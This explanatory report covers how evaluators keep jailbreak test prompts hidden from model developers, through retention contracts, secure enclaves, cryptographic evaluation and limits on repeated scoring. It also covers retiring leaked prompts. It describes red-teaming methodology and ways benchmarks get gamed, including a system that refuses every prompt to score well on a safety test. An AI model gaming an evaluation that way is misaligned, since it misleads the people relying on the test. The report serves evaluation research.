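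Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* gives defence against misuse and cyberattacks as the reason for the 30-day retention policy. That is reasonable, since a company can't detect an attack spread over several days if it deletes each request immediately. Keeping a prompt also doesn't mean training on it. But the policy is awkward for jailbreak evaluators, because the developer keeps the traffic to look for prompts like theirs.

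The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, responded by declining to run its verified tests on Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation promised to publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. By then the foundation had evidently either agreed to terms it found acceptable or used tasks it was willing to expose.

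Other customers objected too. Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September with the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and according to Constellation Research it promises the same privacy as zero retention. An evaluator would still need to find out whether it qualifies and what happens to prompts the safeguards flag.

### Accounts and contracts

The weakest protection is an ordinary account under a name that the developer won't connect with the evaluator. It is mainly useful for preventing special treatment, such as a temporarily stricter filter. The developer still receives the prompts in full, under the retention terms for ordinary customers, and may suspend the account halfway through the test. Payment details or the style of the prompts may also reveal the evaluator's identity.

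A zero-retention contract is better because it reduces the number of copies. The evaluator should make sure it covers flagged prompts, human review and any cloud company in between, and requires the provider to announce changes before they take effect. It should also cover information the provider derives from a prompt, because a monitor could delete the text but keep a note of the attack technique, which might be enough to train against.

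Even a small risk of an accident adds up over many tests. Suppose that each time an evaluator runs its set on a provider's system there is a 2% chance, an invented figure, that the provider keeps a copy despite its promise. If the evaluator tests five providers in each of four rounds, it takes that risk 20 times, and the chance of at least one stored copy is

1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 33%.

The evaluator would probably never find out. It could lower the figure by testing fewer systems or giving each provider a different part of the set, though scores from different parts are harder to compare.

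### Grading a set by its exposure

ARC Prize divides its hidden tasks into two sets. It sends the "semi-private" tasks to outside companies' APIs. It uses the fully private tasks to score its own competition, and only a small number of trusted parties can see them. In ARC-AGI-2, each set has 120 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage" and accepts that the semi-private set carries some risk of leakage. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 environments in each hidden set and 25 public environments, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*.

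The foundation requires a zero-retention agreement from every model provider it tests, but it doesn't treat these agreements as sufficient. It acknowledges that the semi-private tasks may leak slowly, and it limits the number of systems it tests partly for that reason. It also keeps web search off, because a model that searches the web could send parts of a task to another company. The same risk applies to jailbreak tests on systems with web access.

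ARC Prize also compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This warning is useful but not very specific, because the gap is also small when a model solves nearly everything in both sets, even without a leak.

Jailbreak evaluators should copy ARC Prize's distinction between semi-private and private. Under that distinction, an AILuminate prompt that has gone through a vendor's API is semi-private, even if few people at MLCommons have read it. The evaluator can record which companies received each prompt, when, and under what terms. It will need that record later to decide which prompts to retire.

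Commercial models behind APIs are scored on the semi-private tasks, because sending them the fully private ones would make those semi-private too. An evaluator therefore can't use the cleanest set to score the systems that most people want to compare, unless it finds a way to run them without showing anyone the questions.

### Running the model on the evaluator's own machines

If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can easily keep the prompts private by downloading the weights and running the test on its own computers. This is the strongest protection available, because the evaluator doesn't have to trust anyone outside its own organisation. It applies only if the evaluator runs the model itself. When the maker of an open model offers no API, ARC Prize uses another company's, which exposes the tasks much as testing a closed model would. Renting an ordinary cloud computer carries a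 similar but smaller risk, since its owner could in theory read whatever is on it.

Developers of closed models usually won't share their weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. It adds that governments and developers increasingly treat weight security as a national security matter, and that a developer may withhold weights even from some of its own staff. An evaluator that asks for a copy of the weights only to keep its prompts private has little to offer in return.

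### Two ways to keep both secrets

*TRUCE*, by Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, is a system for running a private test under five arrangements. Three require one party to trust another with a secret. The evaluator can trust the developer and use its API, the evaluator can run an open model and ask readers to trust the results, or both can give their material to a third party. The other two are meant to hide both the prompts from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. One uses a secure enclave, a hardware-protected environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The other uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which two computers exchange scrambled messages to compute a joint result without revealing their data to each other.

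Rajore and colleagues timed both methods on public models, using an ordinary machine run by a trusted third party as the baseline. These are their results for three language models.

| Model | Ordinary machine, seconds per item | Enclave, seconds per item | Cryptography, seconds per item | Data exchanged for the whole test with cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | about 1,400 GB |
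| Airavata | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | about 76,000 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | about 199,000 GB |

The enclave slowed Llama 2 by about 1%, while cryptography made it roughly 230 times slower. Rajore and colleagues call the cryptographic overhead "tractable", and it was for their test of about 5,000 short items, which took roughly 18 hours instead of under five minutes. A jailbreak test would take much longer. Their timings are for items of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a chatbot writes its reply one token at a time and does a new round of computation for each. If every token of a 300-token reply took as long as one of their items, a single reply would take about an hour and a set of 1,000 prompts about six weeks. Reusing earlier computation would reduce this, but probably not enough for a model hundreds of times larger.

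Cryptography has one advantage over enclaves: nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. But both sides must know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which developers often want to hide. The fastest versions also assume that both sides run the agreed program faithfully. Of the two methods, only enclaves are currently practical for large closed models.

### How an enclave keeps the prompts hidden

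Trask and colleagues begin by noting that a computer's owner can normally look at any data on the machine and can claim to have run one program while running another. An enclave is meant to prevent both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key. With this key, the chip can produce signatures that nobody else can forge. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything in memory, then destroys it when the enclave stops. The cloud company's own software can't read either key.

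**Attestation** is the enclave's proof of what software it is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the layer before it computes the new layer's hash. The chip signs a report containing all of these hashes. Each party supplies a random number that must appear in its report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, which each party uses to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

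An evaluator can use a hash to confirm which file is running, but not what the file does. Reproducible builds make that possible to check. The software's makers publish the source code and a build process that always produces the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can then build the file, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the signed report. If somebody has substituted other software, one honest outsider can expose it by publishing the mismatch. The lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, are secret, so everyone has to trust the chip maker for those.

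With these pieces in place, the developer and the evaluator can run a test as follows:

1. They agree on the test, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other special power.
2. Both ask the enclave for a signed report and check it against the hashes they expect.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions, such as a fake model or fake prompts, so that each can write working code.
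4. Over encrypted connections, the developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever party or parties they chose, and shuts down.

Reviewing the code matters as much as the encryption, because a program inside the enclave can read the prompts. If it could also send messages out, the developer could collect the prompts without breaking any hardware. But the developer's code may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues propose that each side hide the sensitive parts of its code and let the enclave check that the hidden code calls only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic on arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out, so the evaluator doesn't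 need to know what the hidden code computes.

An enclave hides the prompts but not the scores, and a developer that sees enough released scores can still learn something about the test.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial of this method in 2024. The participants were staff from Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that handles the uploads and approvals. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

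The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to run. Participants found the technical detail difficult and asked for something like the padlock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still named legal agreements and code review, not computing power, as the main bottleneck.

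The 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in Google's cloud on a machine with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and an Intel processor that encrypted the machine's memory. AVERI tested the model first, using prompts from AILuminate's reserve set that covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute then tested it with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. Hiding the replies is essential in a jailbreak test because a reply often repeats much of the request.

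Once a model had processed these prompts, they no longer belonged in the reserve set. But if the enclave worked, Google has no copy, and they are still far less exposed than prompts sent through an API. An evaluator could reasonably put them in a separate category and reuse them in another enclave before sending them anywhere else.

### What AVERI still had to take on trust

The guarantee depends on the cloud company and the hardware maker not colluding against the user. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, the same company AVERI wanted to keep the prompts from. Google would have needed a chip maker's help to break the encryption, and it seems unlikely that the two would collude over a safety score. But Google had other possible ways to access the prompts, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge.

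Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it to use only open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or check all of it against an approved list. This is the most serious limit, because Trask and colleagues warn that untrusted code inside an enclave might copy a user's data out. The model server communicated through a channel that connects programs on the same machine, which should keep prompts off the network if the rest of the system blocked every other way out.

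AVERI also could not fully verify that surrounding system. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody outside Google can reproduce the exact file. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so even an evaluator that suspected Google would have to rely on it to confirm that nothing was wrong.

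The pilot therefore protects very well against accidents, such as a forgotten log that ends up in a training set, but less well against a developer that sets out to steal the prompts. Still, that developer would have to plant code in a system that outsiders partly examine, which is much riskier than reading a log. Using a neutral cloud company would help. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so neither the developer nor the evaluator controlled the machine.

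Secure chips have also failed before. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* mentions several types of attack, including some that infer secrets from timing or other side effects. It expresses hope that discovering these attacks has made the technology more mature. That is plausible, but an evaluator shouldn't put prompts in an enclave if a leak would be catastrophic.

Model size is the other obstacle. The H100 in the pilot has 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them for the weights alone, and Trask and colleagues say frontier models are growing beyond that size. They plan to extend the method to clusters of many machines with encrypted links between them. The 2024 trial's organisers had already pointed out that the timing of messages between processors could reveal proprietary information about the model. For now, an evaluator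 can test a small closed model in an enclave, but nobody has shown that this works for the largest ones.

### Checking that the right prompts met the right model

An enclave can prove that an evaluator sent the system the prompts it committed to, which publishing hashes in advance can't do. In a variant described by Rajore and colleagues, the evaluator first publishes a commitment to each prompt, as it would with hashes. An auditor picks items at random, the evaluator reveals them, and the auditor checks their quality. The enclave then accepts only prompts that match the published commitments, so the evaluator can't show the auditor a good set and then test the system with a bad one.

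The audit itself needs few items. If fewer than 95% of the prompts are sound, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is at most about

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.6%.

MLCommons could show an auditor 100 prompts and still keep nearly all of its official AILuminate test private, because the test is so large. An evaluator with only a few hundred prompts would be giving up a large share of them.

The model is harder to check than the prompts. Attestation shows which software ran, but because the weights are secret, an evaluator cannot directly confirm that the developer uploaded the same ones its customers use. It can check indirectly by sending harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public product, with randomness turned off, and comparing the replies. Close agreement would be fairly good evidence that the models are the same, but a mismatch might only mean that the two machines round numbers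 differently or that the product adds its own instructions.

### What an enclave leaves out

Customers use a model together with any filters around it, and its developer may also monitor their accounts for repeated abuse. Trask and colleagues list the pilot's software as Google's model server, the Gemini libraries and the tools that run the enclave. They don't mention product filters, so the pilot may not have tested the full product.

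In principle, a developer could put its filters in the enclave too. Google's Private AI Compute already processes users' data in a protected cloud environment. When the security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed it, the scope included "AI Safety Modules" alongside the component that serves the model. That one line suggests that safety checks and a model can run together in such an environment, though it gives no evidence of how well the modules work. The evaluator should ask for the same filters and settings that customers get.

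An evaluator can't measure how well account monitoring responds to its prompts while hiding those prompts from the monitor. A developer that suspends people after repeated jailbreak attempts needs a record of those attempts, and an enclave that deletes everything when it shuts down leaves none. A whitelisted channel may also leave monitoring untested, since the provider has agreed in advance not to react to the prompts.

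The best way round this is to use different prompts for different jobs. The evaluator writes one pool and randomly divides its seeds into a private part and an expendable part. It runs both parts in the enclave, but sends only the expendable part to the public product. In an invented example, the expendable prompts succeed 20% of the time in the enclave and 5% of the time on the product, so the product's extra safeguards stop three-quarters of the successful attacks. If the private prompts succeed 24% of the time in the enclave, the estimate for the product is

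24% × (5% ÷ 20%) = 6%.

The calculation assumes that the extra safeguards work equally well on both parts. Dividing the prompts at random makes this assumption reasonable in the first round. But if the developer then trains its filters on the expendable prompts it has seen, the estimate will be too low, so the evaluator needs new expendable prompts for every round.

The same expendable prompts can test account monitoring. The evaluator opens several ordinary accounts and counts how many harmful replies each one receives before the developer suspends it. Preferably, the developer has given permission for such a test at an unannounced time. If accounts last an average of 40 prompts and 5% of the prompts work, an attacker gets about two harmful replies per account (again with invented numbers). How much protection this gives depends on how easily the attacker can open another account.

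## Limiting what repeated scoring reveals

A test set can wear out even if an enclave hides every prompt, because the enclave still has to release the score. A developer that tests its system, changes it and tests again learns whether the change helped on those particular prompts. Part of any improvement will be real, and part will be luck that doesn't carry over to other prompts. If the developer keeps every change that lowers its score, it accumulates both kinds of improvement. This is adaptive overfitting, and it can happen without a leak or any intention to cheat.

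### The best of 27 versions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 27 versions of a system, all equally good, each with a true violation rate of 10%. (The true rate is what the evaluator would find with an unlimited supply of similar prompts.) The evaluator scores each version on 1,000 prompts, so each score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.95 \text{ percentage points}$$

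The lowest of 27 independent scores falls on average about two standard errors below the true rate. The best-scoring version should therefore show about 10% − 2.0 × 0.95% ≈ 8.1%. The developer releases that version and may believe it is the safest, but on 1,000 fresh prompts it would score about 10%.

Versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so luck separates their scores less. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, the expected advantage of the best version is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in 12 families of related models on a public leaderboard of capability tests. The typical family averaged about 0.71, which would put the best of the 27 at about 9.0% instead of 8.1%. But they warn that nobody can infer a private family's correlation from public ones.

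Shared seeds have the opposite effect. In the earlier invented example with ten prompts per seed, they made the variance 2.8 times as large, which would lower the best result among 27 independent versions to about 6.8%.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several unreleased models under anonymous names and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main site between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

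Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It also said that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. The point about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best score is exploiting noise. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high.

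The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They give about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Most of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the site. An unsigned rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation's results depend on an assumed spread in the models' scores. It reports negligible differences among 50 identical submissions. The evidence that companies tested many variants privately is much stronger than any estimate of how much this changed the rankings.

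Private variants also brought in data. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they trained models on different data mixtures, increasing the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. That gain came from seeing users' prompts, which an enclave would prevent, but a developer can still choose the best-scoring variant without seeing any prompts.

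### When each version learns from the last

Picking the best of 27 finished versions is the mild case, because the developer could have built them all before seeing any score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for it. For k systems fixed in advance and n independent prompts, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this chance to δ and solving gives

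$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The error bound grows very slowly with the number of systems, which appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 prompts and a 5% chance that the bound fails, it is 5.9 percentage points for 27 systems and 8.3 for 27,000.

The bound no longer applies once earlier scores influence later systems. A hypothetical true-or-false exam with 1,000 questions shows why. A candidate who knows nothing submits 100 random answer sheets and sees each total. The best sheet will score about 54%. The candidate can do better by taking the 50 or so sheets that scored above 50% and answering each question as most of them did. These sheets average only 51.3%, but their majority vote scores about 57%. With 400 sheets, the best sheet still scores under 55%, while the majority vote reaches about 64%. On a new exam, both methods would score about 50%.

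Each kept sheet beats chance by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and combining k of them multiplies that advantage by roughly √k. The error therefore grows like √(k/n), compared with √((log k)/n) for submissions fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt prove that this attack produces an error of order √(k/n) with probability at least two-thirds.

An analyst can do much the same by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst trying to predict coin flips from 10,000 random variables. The analyst checked which variables seemed to work on a hidden set of 10,000 cases and combined 500 of them. The resulting method scored over 63% accuracy on the same hidden set, although it could do no better than 50% on new cases.

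Real competitions have mostly gone better than this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants submit predictions, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants avoid fitting most of the noise when they respond only to clear improvements. Kaggle also decides the winner on a separate hidden set, so contestants have little to gain from overfitting the public one. A developer has a much stronger incentive to overfit if its only published score comes from the set it is repeatedly scored on.

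Reusing a small set heavily is harder to defend. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 ARC Prize's organisers had acknowledged about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if no entrant had reacted to an earlier score, the formula above would allow an error of up to 25 points.

### Two ways to answer fewer questions

Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout", a hidden set that the evaluator consults through an algorithm called Thresholdout. It suits an evaluator that also has a public practice set:

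1. The developer measures its violation rate on the practice set.
2. The evaluator measures the rate on the private set and compares the two.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the evaluator repeats the practice figure.
4. If they differ by more, the evaluator gives the private figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

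The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold so that no single prompt can influence the answers much. A developer whose practice scores are close to its scores on the private set can ask a great many questions, because each answer reveals almost nothing new.

The formal guarantee requires far more prompts than a jailbreak set can provide. By a calculation from the theorem, keeping 27 answers within five points with 95% confidence would take about 4.7 million prompts, even with a budget of one. That is nearly 400 times as many as AILuminate's official test has in each language. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and still prevented the overfitting, so the method may work well in practice, though the guarantee wouldn't apply.

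The Ladder is simpler, and Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) recommends it as the more accurate choice for leaderboards. In terms of violation rates, it works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size η and starts with no published score.
2. It tests each new version and keeps the result F to itself.
3. If F is lower than the published score R by more than η, the evaluator publishes F, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new R.
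4. Otherwise it publishes the old R again.

The published score can fall only about 1/η times, so most submissions reveal nothing except that they did not improve enough. Blum and Hardt prove that, after t submissions, the chance that R differs from the best true rate so far by more than ε + η is at most

$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

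With the best choice of η, the error over k submissions grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)<sup>1/3</sup>. They also show that no method can do better than √((log k)/n). Hardt (2017) narrowed the gap in *Climbing a shaky ladder* with a randomised version whose error shrinks as n<sup>−0.4</sup>.

For 1,000 prompts and 27 versions, though, the Ladder's bound guarantees only that the error will probably stay below about 31 points. Blum and Hardt's experiments were more encouraging. When they ran an attack like the one on the invented exam against 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

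The drawback of requiring a minimum step is that real progress can go unrecorded. In the invented example, suppose the first version scores exactly 10% and the step is two points. There is about a 30% chance that at least one of the other 26 equally good versions scores below 8%, so the published score usually stays correct. But a version that had improved to 9% would get a new score only about 12% of the time. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that sets the step from the two versions' results on each item, so the step is smaller when the versions behave alike.

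### What the theory leaves out

Kaggle contestants usually see the test items and submit a list of answers, whereas the developer in a private jailbreak test submits a system and sees no prompts. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* how to adapt the attack with random answer sheets to this setting. Their attacker builds systems that each use a random rule to decide, from the text of each incoming prompt, which of two models will answer it. The attacker then combines the rules that scored well, without needing to know what is in the test.

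The attack used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, so an evaluator that allows only a few each year faces little risk from it. Refusing every prompt is a much easier way to score well, but including harmless prompts in the test, as Scale AI's Fortress does, would expose it.

The bounds assume that prompts are independent draws from one large population. When prompts share seeds, n should be the effective number of independent prompts, which is smaller than the total. New techniques break the assumption altogether because they come from outside that population.

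Replies and judges add noise too. If a system answers differently each time, a developer can resubmit it unchanged in the hope of a better score, so the evaluator should return the stored score for unchanged systems. A judge's systematic mistakes are worse, because repeated selection will favour versions whose replies the judge scores too generously. New prompts won't reveal this if the same judge scores the replies, so people need to label a sample of the chosen version's replies.

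### Limiting submissions and hiding detail

The simplest protection is to allow fewer submissions. Singh and colleagues suggest a public limit, such as three variants under test at once for each provider. In the invented example, the best result expected from three versions would be 9.2%, compared with 8.1% from 27. The drawback is that a developer may have to wait months to learn whether a repair worked.

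The limit has to apply to the whole company, including subsidiaries and partners that submit on its behalf. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, even with the Ladder, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

Coarser scores also help, though less than one might expect. Blum and Hardt show that rounding doesn't stop the attack unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 prompts. Rounding to whole percentages therefore achieves very little. Broad grades are better, and an argument from Dwork and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. If the earlier results could have come out in H different ways, the worst-case bound on the error of the final score is

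$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2H/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 points for a developer that has seen no earlier results. It rises to 7.1 points after four results on a five-grade scale and to 12.5 points after four exact scores. After 26 grades it is about 15 points, so evaluators that report only grades still need to limit submissions.

Grades don't stop a developer from picking a version that scored well by chance either. If a score below 9% earns a better grade, each of the 27 versions with a true rate of 10% has about a 13% chance of getting it, and the chance that at least one does is about 98%. A buyer also learns less from a grade than from a score with a margin of error.

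### A separate set for feedback

An evaluator can let developers practise on one hidden set and take the published score from another that it uses once per release. In the invented example, the developer would choose the version that scored 8.1% on the feedback set, and that version would score about 10% on the final set. Nobody needs to estimate correlations or count submissions, because the developer chose the version without any results from the final set.

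*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one contestant's experience, in which the submission with the best public score, 0.856, got only 0.832 on the final set. The submission that did best on the final set, with 0.860, had been in the middle of the public ranking. Anyone choosing by the public score would have discarded the better model, though this is a single anecdote.

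The drawback is that the final score is based on fewer prompts. Splitting 1,000 prompts evenly leaves 500 for the final score, and at a violation rate of 10% the margin of error grows from about 1.9 points to 2.6. The final set also slowly becomes less reliable, since the developer sees its score before building the next release. The evaluator can move used final prompts into the feedback set and replace them with new ones, so prompts that a provider may already have logged are still useful.

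### Publishing every version

Singh and colleagues would forbid anyone to withdraw a score after submission. If the evaluator published all 27 results, readers would see them scattered around 10% and would give the lowest little weight. This takes the evaluator little effort and removes most of the benefit of selecting the best score. However, it could discourage early testing, because few companies want the public to see how an unfinished model failed. Publishing the results together on release day, with code names for the unreleased versions, would address much of that concern.

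Yang and Chen propose that the operator ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer settled on them before seeing any scores. They add that declaring a number doesn't verify it. An evaluator can count its own tests, but it can't see what the developer tried privately on an imitation of the test.

The published score must also be for the product on sale. Arena's April 2026 policy requires a provider to confirm in writing that the model it tested before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until Arena can retest it. This rule prevents substitution, but readers can't learn from it alone how many other versions the provider tried.

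### How much detail to give back

Feedback can improve models as well as threaten the test. The Decoder quotes Chatbot Arena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if early testing helps models suit millions of people. The argument is stronger for safety, because a developer that learns its system is weak against role-play can train against role-play in general, making its users safer on prompts that no evaluator wrote.

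A breakdown by hazard is also much noisier than the overall score. If 1,000 prompts cover eleven hazards, each hazard has about 91 prompts, and a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A developer that reworks its system each time a hazard's rate rises will spend much of its effort responding to random variation.

Detailed results also make a test set unreliable sooner. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of prompts needed grows only with log k for a single ranking, but grows with √k once there are on the order of log k separate criteria. In their attacks on four capability benchmarks, they compared feedback that gave only new overall records with feedback that gave task-by-task scores for any system that no earlier one had matched on every task. The attacker's final system came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials with overall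 records and 95% with task scores. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

An evaluator can give both detailed and summary feedback by splitting its prompts into a feedback set and a final set. A few times a year, developers could get results from the feedback set, broken down by hazard and attack type, with margins of error. They would get only one overall score per release from the final set, and the evaluator could share the breakdown once it retires those prompts.

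## Replacing prompts and keeping scores comparable

Evaluators eventually need to replace their prompts, however carefully they limit submissions and feedback, because the prompts become less useful as a test over time. The new prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones. If a system's violation rate falls from 12% on last year's set to 9% on this year's, its safeguards may have improved, or the new set may just be easier.

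A careful rotation has six steps:

1. The evaluator logs every exposure of every prompt, with the date, recipient, route and retention terms.
2. It retires prompts by a rule that it fixed before seeing any results.
3. It draws replacements to the same written specification, which sets the mix of hazards, attack categories, languages and lengths.
4. It measures how hard the replacements are on models with public weights, running them on its own computers so that no developer receives a prompt.
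5. It runs the old and new sets side by side on several systems.
6. It decides whether to publish the retired prompts.

The evaluator has to set the rule for retiring prompts before seeing the results. Otherwise, if two systems fail on different prompts, the evaluator can put either one ahead by choosing which prompts to drop.

### Deciding when to retire a prompt

Replacing prompts on fixed dates is the easiest rule to announce and audit, but a prompt's age is a poor measure of how much it has been exposed. An evaluator that tests two systems a year would discard prompts that are still usable, and one that tests 30 might keep using prompts long after a provider has stored them.

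Counting exposures tracks the risk more closely. Suppose again that each exposure carries a 2% chance that the provider keeps a copy despite its promise. After five exposures, the chance that somebody has stored the prompt is 9.6%, so an evaluator that wants to stay below 10% would retire it then. Exposures through a secure enclave should count for less. If the risk there were 0.1% each time, the same limit would allow about 100 of them. However, the evaluator has to guess these probabilities.

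An evaluator can also check for leakage by comparing a system's violation rates on prompts its developer has received and on matched reserve prompts. As with the gap between public and private sets, the comparison is most reliable if the evaluator wrote all the prompts together and chose at random which to use first. If the violation rate is clearly lower on the prompts the developer received, the system has probably benefited from exposure to them.

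This is the most direct reason to retire a prompt, but it takes a lot of prompts to establish. With 500 prompts in each group and a violation rate of about 10%, the margin of error on the difference is 3.7 percentage points. The evaluator would need about 1,350 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7%. Checking a closed system through its API also uses up the reserve, because the provider then receives those prompts too. An evaluator that checks ten systems at the usual 5% significance level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has leaked.

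By the time evidence of a leak is clear, the evaluator may already have published several inflated scores. An exposure limit is therefore the best everyday rule, supplemented by a maximum age for prompts the evaluator seldom uses. If a system fails a leakage check, the evaluator should immediately retire the affected prompts for every developer, so that all systems face the same test.

### MLCommons's stewardship plan

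In April 2026, MLCommons announced a plan, which it calls continuous prompt stewardship, for replacing prompts without fixed dates. MLCommons would retire prompts that no longer distinguish between systems, that nearly every system passes, or whose results duplicate those of other prompts.

This rule works better for old prompts than for leaked ones. If one developer trains on a prompt and the others don't, that prompt may separate the systems more sharply than before, so the evaluator would keep it.

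The rule can also hide progress. In a hypothetical example, the average system violates on 20% of 1,000 prompts. A year later, developers have cut that to 10%, and 600 of the prompts no longer work on any system. The other 400 produce all 100 of the average system's violations, a rate of 25%. If the evaluator replaces the 600 with prompts as hard as the 400, the published average will rise from 20% to 25%, even though systems violate half as often on the original prompts.

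Whenever MLCommons adds or retires prompts, it intends to recompute the balance of the whole set, including the spread of difficulty and the coverage of each hazard, and to commission new prompts to fill any gaps. This would keep scores comparable if MLCommons measured difficulty on a fixed group of older models. If it uses current models instead, the test will get harder as they improve.

Under the plan, qualified people would also review prompts whose responses the automated judge can't score with confidence. Benchmark operators usually keep these prompts and accept noisy scores, or quietly drop them. MLCommons argues that they often test the most important boundaries. It plans to report how much of the set people have checked, broken down by hazard.

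MLCommons has promised a paper with the full selection criteria. Outsiders will need the exact thresholds, and the date MLCommons set them, to check that it didn't choose them to suit the results.

### Selecting from a generated pool

Writing good prompts by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They ran published attack methods on four small open models to turn the requests into a large pool of candidate prompts, and recorded how many of the four models each candidate jailbroke. They then selected a test set from the pool and tried it on models they hadn't used to build it.

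The table gives their results for single-message attacks on the ten models in the main experiment. Two models count as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their scores don't overlap.

| How they selected prompts | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models separated, out of 45 | Harmful requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 39 | 95% |
| Most successful overall | 81.8% | 32 | 77.5% |
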